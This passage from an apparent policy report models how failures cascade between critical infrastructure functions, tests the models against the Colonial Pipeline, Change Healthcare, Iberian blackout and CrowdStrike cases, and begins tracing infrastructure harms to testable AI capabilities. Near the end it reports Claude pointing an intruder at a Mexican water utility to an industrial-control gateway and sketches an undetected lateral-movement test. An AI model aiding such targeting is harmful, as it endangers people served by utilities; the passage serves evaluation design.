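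Reachability alone cannot rank functions, because a failure in any of the 33 functions that pipelines need could in principle reach the pipelines and, from there, everything else. More than half of the list would tie for first place. Loops are also common. In CISA's graph, each of the 33 functions both supports pipelines and depends on them through some chain. According to CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, mutual dependence seldom occurs, which may be true of direct links.

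Other ways of counting help only a little. Counting direct dependants distinguishes between functions, but it gives a link whose failure would close a hospital within an hour the same weight as one whose failure would delay some paperwork. Reinhardt and colleagues also counted the separate paths between two functions, because more paths may give a disruption more ways to spread from one to the other. That count tends to rise as analysts divide functions more finely, so it partly reflects how they chose to divide them.

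CISA has since made the graph more selective. Its analysts listed the resources that each function provides and requires, such as electricity or transport, and matched the two lists. Secor, Koolman and colleagues report in *Implementation of a Holistic Risk Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (2024) that this mistakenly added many indirect and delayed links. The analysts then kept only direct, high-impact links that take effect within a week, the same time limit Norway uses to define a vital function. They also rebuilt the breakdowns of the functions, because several research teams had used different methods to produce the early ones. The figures from the pipeline test predate these changes, and the newer graph is probably less dense.

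Even the newer graph doesn't include how strongly one function depends on another, which is what a tester most needs for a ranking. Secor and colleagues list strength as a key attribute of links between individual assets, but for links between functions they list only the resource that passes along them. They also hadn't yet checked the links against real events, though they planned to.

### Measuring the size of a cascade

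To compare functions, an analyst needs to know how much of one function's output is lost when another fails. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, calculated this by adapting Wassily Leontief's model of how industries buy from one another, which economists use to work out how a change in one industry affects the rest. They applied its mathematics to inoperability, the share of a function's normal output that has been lost, measured from 0 to 1.

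The inoperability of function i has two parts, what it loses because of other functions and what it loses directly:

qᵢ = (aᵢ₁q₁ + aᵢ₂q₂ + … + aᵢₙqₙ) + cᵢ

Here qᵢ is the inoperability of function i, and cᵢ is the direct loss from an attack or accident. The coefficient aᵢⱼ is the inoperability that each unit of inoperability in function j causes in function i. A coefficient of 0.5 means losing all of function j would halve function i's output.

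There is one such equation for every function. Written together, with A as the table of coefficients, they become:

q = Aq + c

Moving Aq to the left gives (I − A)q = c, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The solution is:

q = (I − A)⁻¹c

The inverse matrix (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. The direct loss is c, the loss one link away is Ac, and the loss two links away is A²c. The model therefore includes every chain in the graph but reduces the effect of each chain according to the strength of its links.

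This works only if the knock-on losses shrink with each round. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) expresses this condition by writing the model as a repeated calculation, which settles at the solution above if A is stable. If two functions each depended completely on the other, a loss would circulate between them without shrinking, and the formula would give no answer.

The following example is constructed for illustration, and its coefficients are invented.

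| Function | Dependence on electricity | Dependence on communications |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | none | 0.2 |
| Communications | 0.5 | none |
| Payments | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Water | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Nothing in the example depends on payments or water. Suppose an attack directly removes 10% of the electricity supply. Communications lose half of whatever electricity loses, and electricity loses a further fifth of whatever communications lose. Electricity's equation is therefore q = 0.2 × 0.5 × q + 0.10, which gives 0.10 ÷ 0.9, or 0.111. The other results follow from it:

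- Communications: 0.5 × 0.111 = 0.056
- Payments: 0.3 × 0.111 + 0.6 × 0.056 = 0.067
- Water: 0.4 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 0.056 = 0.050

Electricity loses more than the attack directly removes, because the grid needs communications, which the attack also weakens. Payments lose more than communications do, even though their direct dependence on electricity is weaker. Half of the loss in payments comes through communications, so an analysis of direct links alone would miss it.

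The four losses add up to 0.283. Dividing this total by the direct loss of 0.10 gives electricity a dependence weight of 2.83, so each unit of direct loss in electricity causes 2.83 units of loss across the four functions. The same calculation gives communications a weight of 2.27. Payments and water each have a weight of 1 because their failure harms none of the other functions in the example.

Water can be important even with a weight of 1, because the dependence weight adds up shares of lost output and treats them all alike. Losing a tenth of the water supply counts the same as losing a tenth of card payments, so an analyst has to estimate separately how much people suffer when each function stops.

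The order of the weights can also depend on a single uncertain coefficient. The example sets electricity's dependence on communications at 0.2. At 0.5, electricity and communications would both have a weight of 3.4, and above 0.5 communications would rank first. Grid engineers might well disagree by that much. Anyone who publishes such weights should therefore vary the coefficients and report which functions keep their rank.

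### Where the input-output model goes wrong

Haimes and Jiang presented the linear form of their model as a first approximation, and it can give impossible answers for large losses. If an attack in the example removed all communications, the formula would put their inoperability at 1.11, a loss of 111% of output, because it adds the feedback from electricity to a loss that is already total. An analyst can cap the result at 1, but simple matrix algebra then no longer gives the exact answer.

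The model also adds losses together when they may overlap. A card terminal needs both power and a network connection, so losing the network makes no difference once the power is out. In other cases, a small loss does no harm because a battery or a second supplier covers it. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) says that computable general equilibrium models, another family of economic methods, capture non-linear effects and the substitution of one service for another. To use them for critical functions, a tester would need to know how easily each user can switch services, which is harder to find out than what each user buys.

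Another weakness is that the basic model averages over place and time, so it may overlook risks concentrated in one area. A 10% loss of electricity, for example, could mean that everybody has slightly less power or that one region in ten has none. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe a version with several regions, which needs data on the flows between them.

The coefficients usually come from US Bureau of Economic Analysis data on what industries buy from one another. These data are convenient, but spending is a poor measure of need. A bank may spend very little on electricity and still be unable to open without it. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) describes an argument by Dietzenbacher and Miller that inoperability calculated from economic data is Leontief's ordinary result divided by normal output. If they are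 right, as the algebra suggests, calculating inoperability this way adds no information about physical dependence.

In Leontief's original model, losses spread from buyers to sellers. When people buy fewer cars, for example, carmakers order less steel. Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, present the standard inoperability model in this form, with c as a fall in final demand, although their study of inventories starts from a loss of production. The effects of a power cut mostly spread the other way, from the supplier to its customers. An analyst who copied the economic coefficients without reversing the direction could therefore rank functions by how much they buy rather than by how much others need them.

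Asking engineers and operators for the coefficients avoids some of these problems, but they may estimate total effects, when each coefficient should measure only the direct effect of one function on another. If a payments expert's estimate of the effect of a blackout includes the disruption caused by failed communications, the model will count that disruption twice. CISA's analysts had a similar difficulty when indirect links were included in their list.

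### Adding time

The basic model gives the size of a loss but not how long it lasts. Barker and Santos use a dynamic version that calculates inoperability period by period:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

The expression in brackets is the gap between the loss that current conditions would eventually produce and the loss a function has now. K holds a resilience coefficient for each function, the share of that gap the function closes in one period. When no gap remains, the result matches the basic model.

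Recovery speed can matter more than the size of the initial loss. In another constructed example, two functions that depend on nothing else each lose 10% of their output in a brief fault. One has a resilience coefficient of 0.5 a day and the other 0.1. The first halves its loss every day, while the second is still missing almost 5% of its output after a week. By the time both have recovered, the first has lost a fifth of a day's normal output and the second a whole day's, although the basic model would treat the two faults as equal.

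Because each function has only one coefficient, it deteriorates and recovers at the same speed in the equation. A water company with a full reservoir fits this poorly, since it might keep running for days after losing power and then restart quickly when power returned. Barker and Santos handle such cases by adding inventory, so that customers lose nothing until the stock runs out. For products that are hard to store, such as electricity, backup generators can serve the same purpose.

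These refinements need more data. Economic tables do not contain resilience coefficients, so analysts have to estimate them from past disruptions or expert judgement. National accounts do record stocks, but not always under the industry that depends on them. In input-output accounting, for example, coal in a power station's yard counts as coal inventory, even though it keeps the power station running.

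### How coupled networks collapse

In the input-output model, doubling the direct loss always doubles the total loss. Real networks may instead hold up under growing damage and then fail all at once. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) shows how this can happen, using percolation theory, the mathematics of how a network falls apart as it loses nodes.

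Their model has two networks of equal size, which can stand for power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station. Within each network, the links are random. A node works only if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network and its partner also works. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them.
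2. Stations that have lost their connection to the main cluster also stop, and so do their computers.
3. Those losses cut other computers off from their main cluster, and the stations that rely on them stop.
4. The failures pass back and forth until no more nodes drop out.

When both networks have the same average number of links per node, k, the solution is short. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and P the share still working at the end. For a single network:

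P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

For the coupled pair:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. It appears once for a single network and is squared for the coupled pair, where this condition must hold in both networks. The table below gives the solutions for an average of four links per node.

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
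|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually until it has lost three quarters of its nodes. The coupled pair looks only somewhat weaker at first, but it collapses completely when the initial failure grows from 38% to 39% of nodes. Just before the collapse, about 31% of its nodes still work. In general, the pair collapses once fewer than 2.4554 ÷ k of the nodes survive the initial failure, compared with 1 ÷ k for a single network.

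Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, for the same average number of links, coupled networks with a few highly connected hubs are more vulnerable to random failure than coupled networks without them. The reverse is true of single networks, because most random failures miss the hubs. When two networks are coupled, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it.

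The exact thresholds should not be applied to real infrastructure. Engineers do not connect power stations at random, many stations can run for a while without their control computers, and part of a grid can sometimes keep working after it separates from the rest. A review, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers pairs of networks in which only some of the nodes depend on the other network. The mathematics is also exact only for infinitely large networks. It is of little use for a graph of 55 functions, although it may describe the thousands of assets behind one of them.

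The main lesson for AI testing is that harm may not grow in proportion to the number of successful attacks. If an AI model helped an attacker hit twice as many substations, the damage could be far more than double. Tang, Piao and colleagues (2025) note in *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks* that failures tend to stay local until a network reaches its breaking point, so a small exercise could understate the danger. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which parts of a city's linked electricity, road, communication and building networks would fail after an initial disruption. Their method requires a map of individual assets and their links, which an AI developer is unlikely to have for a whole country.

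### Which model to use

| Model | Data needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Directed graph | Whether each function depends on each other function | Every link counts equally |
| Input-output model | A strength for every link, and the direct loss | Losses are proportional and add up; nobody finds a substitute |
| Dynamic input-output model | The same, with a recovery speed for each function | Each function deteriorates and recovers at a constant rate |
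| Percolation model | The pattern of links within and between networks | Nodes cut off from the main cluster stop completely |

A developer comparing functions across a whole country should probably start with the graph and then use the input-output model. A graph limited to strong, fast links would show that many of the 2,970 possible coefficients are close to zero, and experts could then focus on the rest. The dynamic and percolation models are more useful later, for a few functions where the developer can get recovery times or a map of the assets.

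### RAND's ranking of the functions

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have done a version of this calculation for the National Critical Functions. In *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions*, Prier, Strong and Welburn (2023) matched the functions to industries in a commercial set of economic input-output tables. They modelled losses as passing from suppliers to customers because they expected the effects on customers to be larger than those on suppliers. For each function they estimated a multiplier, which they interpret as the value that a dollar of its output generates across all the functions. Pipelines had the highest multiplier, at 1.81.

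Many functions did not fit the industries neatly. Nine, including food production, housing and supply chains, were too broad to receive a multiplier. Six functions of government, such as public safety and elections, received a multiplier of exactly 1. Payments and consumer banking share a multiplier because they belong to the same industries in the tables. The same is true of water supply and wastewater. A tester therefore cannot use the ranking to decide whether food matters more than payments, or whether an attack on water supply would do more damage than one on wastewater treatment.

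Prier and colleagues also published a matrix of the links between 33 functions or groups of functions, with a total for each. Ranking them by these totals gives a very different order.

| Function | Multiplier in the main ranking | Total in the matrix of links |
|---|---|---|
| Transport materials by pipeline | 1.81 | 1.32 |
| Provide capital markets and investment activities | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Provide radio broadcast access network services | 1.70 | 1.43 |
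| Educate and train | 1.64 | 1.13 |
| Provide payment, clearing and settlement services | 1.63 | 2.90 |
| Provide medical care | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Explore for and extract fuels | 1.49 | 2.96 |
| Supply water | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| Distribute electricity | 1.18 | 1.55 |

Education is fourth in the main ranking but 28th of 33 in the matrix, while fuel extraction rises to first. The paper's abstract lists "Operate Core Network" first among the top functions, although its multiplier of 1.51 puts it behind 13 others. These differences are too large for a developer to treat any one ranking as settled.

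Prier and colleagues caution that their multipliers are based on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and do not account for substitution, such as sending fuel by rail when a pipeline closes. A function with a low multiplier but a large output can have a larger total effect than one with a high multiplier. They also say that the results show the strength of economic relationships and do not rank the functions by importance to society.

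"Educate and Train" shows why this distinction matters. Its multiplier is higher than those for medical care, water and electricity distribution, but an economic multiplier doesn't measure how soon a disruption causes harm. Schools close safely every summer, whereas losing water harms a town the same day. Prier and colleagues mention education as a particular concern during the pandemic. Long school closures do real harm, but it builds up over months and years.

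Electricity has the opposite problem, because its low multiplier reflects what customers pay for it, which is little compared with what they would lose in a blackout. Fuel reserves come out even lower, at 0.91, partly because RAND had to give them the same figure as fuel refining. A reserve earns little in an ordinary year because its main purpose is to maintain supply temporarily when a pipeline or refinery stops. To find the functions whose loss would be urgent, a tester has to ask the people who run each function how long it could keep going without each supply.

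## Checking the models against real cascading failures

Modellers can check their models against past failures, because investigators have recorded what stopped, how soon and for how long. Three well-known cases were cascades: the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the attack on the American payments firm Change Healthcare in 2024 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025. A fourth, the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, was a common-cause failure.

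One way to tell a cascading failure from separate failures with a shared cause is to ask whether repairing whatever failed first would restore the rest. Trains in Spain could run again once the power returned. After the CrowdStrike update, repairing an airline's computers did not fix a hospital's, because the update had crashed both directly.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on the company's business network. The chief executive told Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) that nobody yet knew whether the attackers had also reached the network that controls the pipeline. A supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe. The fuel stopped because people decided to stop it, so an analyst who recorded only the pipeline's dependence on its control computers would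 have missed how the failure spread from the business network to the pipeline.

Colonial can carry more than 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and other fuels a day, and supplies nearly half of what the East Coast uses. According to a homeland security bulletin obtained by ABC News and reported by Good Morning America, it supplies over 70% of the transport fuel in Georgia, Tennessee, Virginia and the Carolinas. The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, after a shutdown of five and a half days.

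Storage provided most of the protection. S&P Global (2021) quoted an International Energy Agency analyst as saying that the eastern United States had about 20 days' worth of petrol in stock. *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (US Energy Information Administration, 2021) also describes some substitutes. Ships could supply ports such as Savannah and Charleston, and the Northeast could use its own refineries and imports. A smaller parallel pipeline could carry 720,000 barrels a day, under a third of Colonial's 2.5 million, but CISA understood that it was already running at or near capacity.

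East Coast fuel stocks fell by 4.6 million barrels over six days, according to Reinhardt and colleagues. That is about a third of the roughly 14 million barrels Colonial could have carried at full capacity during the shutdown. There was almost no shortage at the far end of the line, in New York Harbor, where the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that petrol stocks had fallen by just 0.1% by the fourth day.

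In the Southeast, however, more than 1,000 filling stations had run dry by the fifth day, mainly because of panic buying, according to analysts quoted by Fortune (2021).

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown raised gas prices in the affected areas by an average of only 4 cents a gallon, according to a study described in the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). Most of the increase came after the pipeline had reopened. The economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria used daily prices in individual cities to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of rising demand as the pandemic eased. The price increase understates the harm because it leaves out the time people spent queuing and the trips they could not make.

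A function model would probably have ranked the Colonial pipeline near the top. RAND's economic ranking, published two years after the attack but based on pre-pandemic data, gave pipelines the highest multiplier of all the functions. CISA had also chosen a cyberattack on Colonial as the pilot scenario for its graph before the real attack.

That choice is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds. Reinhardt and colleagues explain that CISA picked the pipeline partly because its analysts had already studied pipelines closely and had data on the consequences of a disruption. Pipelines were also among the first functions they had broken down. The choice shows that experts could recognise a plausible and serious target, but not that the graph could have found it, because the analysts chose the scenario first and then used it to test the graph. They also did not publish a list of rival scenarios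 with probabilities, so others cannot count the misses as well as the hit.

### Change Healthcare, February 2024

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. In 2024 it was handling about 15 billion transactions a year. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth, told Congress that criminals had used stolen credentials to enter through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. Nine days after breaking in, on 21 February 2024, they encrypted Change's systems, and UnitedHealth disconnected them to contain the attack.

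The failure spread mainly through money and information. Pharmacies could not check what a patient's insurance would cover, and hospitals could not submit claims. UnitedHealth restored electronic prescribing after about two weeks, but medical claims took longer.

Cash was the main buffer. A hospital can keep treating patients for a while without being paid, but a small practice with little in the bank may struggle within weeks to pay its staff. Some providers switched to rival claims processors or to paper, which took time and extra work. UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to providers by the start of May.

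The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, of which 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. The association represents hospitals that were seeking help at the time, and "effects" can range from a delayed authorisation to a missed treatment, so the figures are better evidence of how widespread the disruption was than of how severe it was. UnitedHealth put its own cost for the year at about $3 billion.

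A model of the 55 National Critical Functions would have found only part of this risk. The list includes medical care, payments and insurance, and RAND's matrix of economic links, published the year before the attack, gives payments and medical care high totals. But the list doesn't include medical claims processing, and an analyst couldn't tell from a function's name or multiplier that one company does so much of this processing. To find that out, the analyst would have to break the functions down further and record each provider's market share.

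### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation from the association of European grid operators, traces the blackout of 28 April to several weaknesses in how Spain controlled the voltage on its grid, rather than to a single root cause. Generators disconnect to protect themselves when the voltage rises too high. Some of those that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no useful work but strongly affects voltage. Their loss raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators.

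The main sequence was very fast:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three generation losses add up to 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of what Spain eventually lost. The trade publication Digital Substation gives that final loss as 25,638 megawatts, the country's entire demand, and Portugal lost all of its 5,900 megawatts. A model in which damage grows in proportion to the initial loss cannot reproduce this kind of collapse. The percolation model can produce a sudden collapse, but it does so by cutting nodes off from a network, whereas here the generators disconnected because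 the voltage was too high.

Both countries' defence plans automatically disconnected some customers, which helps when there is too little generation. This disconnection could not stop the blackout because the problem was excessive voltage, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage further. Spain also had equipment that absorbs reactive power, but operators had to switch it on by hand. About 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

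Other functions failed within minutes or hours. García Rábade (2026) recalls in *A de apagón* that Spain lost communications as well as light. The worst problems during the blackout were on the railways, according to Smartgridsinfo (2025), and people were stuck on trains in both Spain and Portugal. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reported restoring 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

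The financial loss is harder to establish. Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026) reports that the energy company Repsol is suing Spanish power firms for €120 million, but this is one company's claim.

RAND's economic model did not rank electricity near the top, although any model based on physical need would have. RAND modelled the United States, which has a different grid from Spain's, but trains in both countries need power for the same reasons.

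### Common causes: CrowdStrike and COVID-19

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Windows software, and the computers that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres had trouble on the same morning because the update crashed their own computers, without another of them having to fail first.

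CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff had to restart many of them by hand, one at a time. The best buffer was using different security software, or keeping some work on computers that did not run Windows. Some organisations also used paper. Most computers were working again within days, but Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Delta's trouble came partly from a cascade within the company, whose crew-scheduling system fell behind and could not match crews to aircraft. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

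No ranking of functions would have singled out this failure. The nearest entry on CISA's list is the provision of information technology products and services, and even a high rank for that entry would not have pointed to one vendor's security software.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a common cause of disruption across several functions, because infection, quarantine and closed schools kept staff away from hospitals, food plants and transport at the same time. The workforce is not one of the 55 functions, so the loss of staff cannot be entered once in a model of how those functions depend on each other. In the input-output model, the analyst has to enter a direct loss for every function that is short of staff.

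In the constructed example with four functions, an attack that directly removes 10% of electricity causes a total loss of 0.283. With the same dependence weights, a staff shortage that directly removes only 5% of each function causes a loss of 0.05 × (2.83 + 2.27 + 1 + 1), or 0.355. The shortage does more damage because it affects all four functions, but a ranking of single functions would still put electricity first and would omit staff.

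CISA's function list was still useful in the pandemic. GAO reports that the agency used it to analyse the effects on infrastructure, support vaccine manufacturers and write guidance on essential workers. CISA published that guidance on 19 March 2020 and updated it four times. A list of functions suits this kind of guidance because officials can go through it and ask which jobs must continue for each function. However, this is CISA's own account of its work, and nobody compared the guidance with what officials would have advised without the list.

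### What a static model leaves out

A static model, which has no element of time, leaves out four things that made a large difference in these cases.

**How long a backup lasts.** A region with 20 days of fuel in stock can last about 44 days if it loses 45% of its supply (20 ÷ 0.45), or about 29 days if it loses 70%. Both periods are much longer than the Colonial shutdown, which is why a severe loss of deliveries had little effect on prices. But both are overestimates, because the calculation treats the region as one tank and assumes all the fuel in it can be used. A full depot in New Jersey doesn't help a driver in Georgia, and a depot can't draw down its last few days of stock without disrupting deliveries.

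**Improvisation.** Within hours of the attack, Colonial's staff were running some local lines by hand. A model with fixed coefficients would have overestimated the loss on those lines. Staff also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline while its control system was down. Colonial's executives still decided that paying the ransom and restarting the computers would be quicker. The ability to work manually can also disappear. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, Colonial's CEO, Blount, told senators that many of the older workers who knew how to run the system manually had been retiring. An analyst who measured the pipeline's dependence on computers ten years earlier would probably have got a lower figure.

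Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout operators have to begin with the few that can start without it. They use these to power small areas called islands, then join the islands while keeping supply and demand in balance. Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, after some failed attempts.

Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, later inspected nine hydroelectric stations and a distribution company. According to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026), the regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but also found that some of the stations in the restart plans had been unavailable and that nobody had fully tested the process. With worse luck, the same blackout could have lasted much longer. A static model would have produced the same result for the shorter and longer blackouts, because the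 initial loss would have been the same size.

Restarting a pipeline is also slow, but that is because fuel has to travel its length and depots need time to refill. The fuel-price service OPIS (2021) puts the journey along the full length of Colonial's main petrol line at 18 to 21 days.

**Panic and loss of trust.** Panic buying can create a shortage that the lost supply would not have caused by itself. Suppose the average car uses a third of a tank of petrol a week and has half a tank left when news of a shutdown breaks. If every driver fills up within two days, filling stations have to supply half a tank per car, which is ten or eleven days of normal sales. Many will run dry even if every delivery arrives on time.

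Bussewitz and Tucker (2021) reported in *Ransom paid, fuel is flowing—but the Colonial Pipeline mess will linger* that queues continued after the pipeline restarted, partly because drivers were still buying more than they needed. An analyst could add panic to a model as a link between news and demand. But the strength of that link would depend on what officials say, what people see on their phones and whether their neighbours are queuing, all of which may be hard to predict from past data.

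### How accurate are the predictions?

To measure a cascade model's accuracy, a researcher would have to compare its prediction for a particular failure with what happened. Few good comparisons of this kind cover several critical functions. Developers of cascade models more often compare one model with another.

Tang and colleagues report that their model of a city's linked networks predicted the size of a cascade with 28.52% less error than leading models. They also report an 18.03% improvement in precision, the share of predicted failures that are correct, and a 29.17% improvement in recall, the share of actual failures that the model predicts. These gains are substantial but relative, so if a rival model were off by 10,000 buildings, this one would still be off by more than 7,000. A tester needs to know the absolute error in a real event before relying on such a model to forecast losses.

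CISA's assessment during the Colonial shutdown is closer to a real prediction. GAO reproduces three examples from it. Depots on the East Coast would begin to empty, while those on the Gulf Coast would fill up and force refineries to slow down. Demand for fuel trucks and barges would rise sharply. Supply chains that rely on vehicles could suffer, affecting companies elsewhere in the country.

The first part of this was right, since East Coast stocks did fall. The warning of wider supply chain disruption applied to a prolonged shutdown, and the pipeline restarted too soon to test it. None of the three examples mentions panic buying, which analysts blamed for most of the empty filling stations. CISA's examples give the direction of each effect but not its size, so nobody can calculate how large the errors were. The examples suggest that analysts with a function list can trace the physical route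 of a cascade quite well but are more likely to miss what the public will do.

There may also be a limit to how accurate such forecasts can become. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that systems with many interacting parts are inherently unpredictable, because small changes in their connections can lead to very different results. Their example is a power cut that brings down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. The Iberian blackout supports their argument, because its outcome depended on details that a national model of 55 functions will never contain. These included the protection settings of individual generators, many of which differed from the official requirements, and how quickly operators could switch equipment by hand.

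### Can the models still put functions in order?

Testers choosing what to examine first only need a model that ranks the functions correctly, even if its estimate of every loss is wrong. The cases give some evidence on whether the rankings are correct. The table compares RAND's two measures of economic dependence with how soon each failure affected people or other services.

| Failure | Closest function on CISA's list | RAND multiplier | Total in RAND's matrix | Time until others felt it |
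|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | Transport materials by pipeline | 1.81 | 1.32 | Days |
| Change Healthcare | Provide payment, clearing and settlement services | 1.63 | 2.90 | Hours for pharmacies, weeks for many hospitals |
| Iberian blackout | Distribute electricity | 1.18 | 1.55 | Minutes |
| CrowdStrike update | None that is specific enough | None | None | Hours |

The main multiplier ranks pipelines first and electricity last, the reverse of the order a tester concerned with urgent harm would want. The matrix does slightly better because it ranks electricity above pipelines, but it ranks payments well above both.

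Spain's blackout stopped far more than the Colonial shutdown, and much sooner, most likely because fuel can sit in a tank for weeks, while most users of electricity have no store of it. The size of the initial loss does not explain the difference. The East Coast lost nearly half its fuel deliveries for five and a half days, equivalent to about two and a half days of normal supply. Spain lost all its electricity for at most 18 and a half hours, or roughly three quarters of a day. By that measure, the Colonial shutdown was more than three times as large. The comparison is rough, because the two events happened in different countries and nobody measured their effects in the same way.

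The models are therefore good enough to sort functions into broad groups, provided that the analyst records how long each function can last without its supplies. Electricity and communications would belong in a group whose failures spread within hours, and fuel pipelines in a group whose failures usually take days or weeks to spread. The evidence does not justify a finer ranking, such as placing the eighth function above the ninth, or any ranking based on economic multipliers alone. CISA's later decision to keep only strong links that take effect within a week was an improvement, though a one-week cutoff is too coarse to separate electricity from fuel.

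Even this modest conclusion rests on a few cases that are famous because they spread. A fair test would also include failures that stayed small. A developer could record a model's ranking of functions, collect every outage above a fixed size over the next few years, and divide the knock-on losses from each by the direct loss. If functions with high dependence weights did not produce larger ratios than those with low weights, the developer would have good reason to drop the weights and rely on operators' estimates of how long they can manage without each supply. Common causes, such as shared software or a staff shortage, would need a separate test because the ranking does not include them.

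## From a function's failure to a capability that can be tested

Electricity failures spread much faster than fuel pipeline failures, which is a good reason to test for threats to electricity first. A model can't attempt a whole function, so a tester has to work back from the function's failure to a task that a model can try in a closed environment and that somebody can score.

Several groups have built tests around the kind of equipment that power and water companies use, but none started from a ranked list of functions, so the worked example for electricity distribution is hypothetical.

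### The tracing procedure

The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick a subfunction, such as treating water within supplying water.
2. List the ways it could fail. CISA's definition of a critical function names disruption, corruption and dysfunction. Water treatment could stop, it could continue with false quality readings, or it could run badly and let through water that is unsafe to drink.
3. For each route to failure, find the human skill or labour that limits it now. The limit may be knowledge that few people have, or work that takes many people a long time.
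4. Ask whether an AI model could remove that limit. If the real limit is something else, such as physical access to a site, there is little point in testing the model for that route.
5. Define a task that depends on the limiting skill or labour, and a threshold at which the model has removed the limit.

From the third step on, this closely resembles the way developers already turn a harm domain into a test.

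Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, set out the closest published procedure. They start with the decision the results will inform, such as whether to release a model. They then describe the threat, choose specific scenarios, identify the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and set a threshold. A capability makes a critical difference if it removes a bottleneck, does the hardest part of the work or lets the attacker operate on a much larger scale.

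Gekker and colleagues use the running example of a software developer who works for an infrastructure company and has no security training. The developer can already program and knows the company's systems, so a model doesn't need to be tested for those skills. They choose to test for the ability to move from one computer to others in the company's network while running harmful code. The threshold they suggest is doing this without standard security software detecting it.

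That test would be the same for a waterworks, a bank or a railway, because the example treats all critical infrastructure alike. A tester who starts from one function, such as water supply, also has to ask what the intruder would need to know to stop the water.

Recent attacks suggest that attackers often lack this knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary break-ins, and only a handful reached machinery. An intruder at an Israeli food producer understood refrigeration well enough to destroy the compressors, but whoever wrote a program to sabotage Israeli water plants had finished only the part that spreads between computers, not the part that would have affected the water.

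AI may already supply some of the missing knowledge. During an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, the attacker was looking for data to steal until Anthropic's Claude identified a gateway to the industrial systems as a valuable target. The attempt to get through the gateway failed because the utility's passwords were good enough. Knowledge was therefore only one of the attacker's limits, and a tester who considered only knowledge would have overestimated how much the model helped.

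The fourth step also requires a comparison with what attackers can do without AI. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has targeted industrial controllers in water and energy systems. The group could reach the controllers from outside and did not need to find a flaw in them. AI would add little to such an attack, and restricting access to the controllers would do more good than testing a model.

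### A worked example: electricity distribution

Suppose one subfunction of distributing electricity is to switch local lines on and off and protect them from faults, and that this work is done largely at substations. A tester might list four ways this subfunction could fail.

| Route to failure | Kind of failure | What limits it now | Could a model remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody disconnects customers through the control systems of many substations | Disruption | Few people understand both the control systems and the equipment, and preparing for many sites takes a long time | Possibly |
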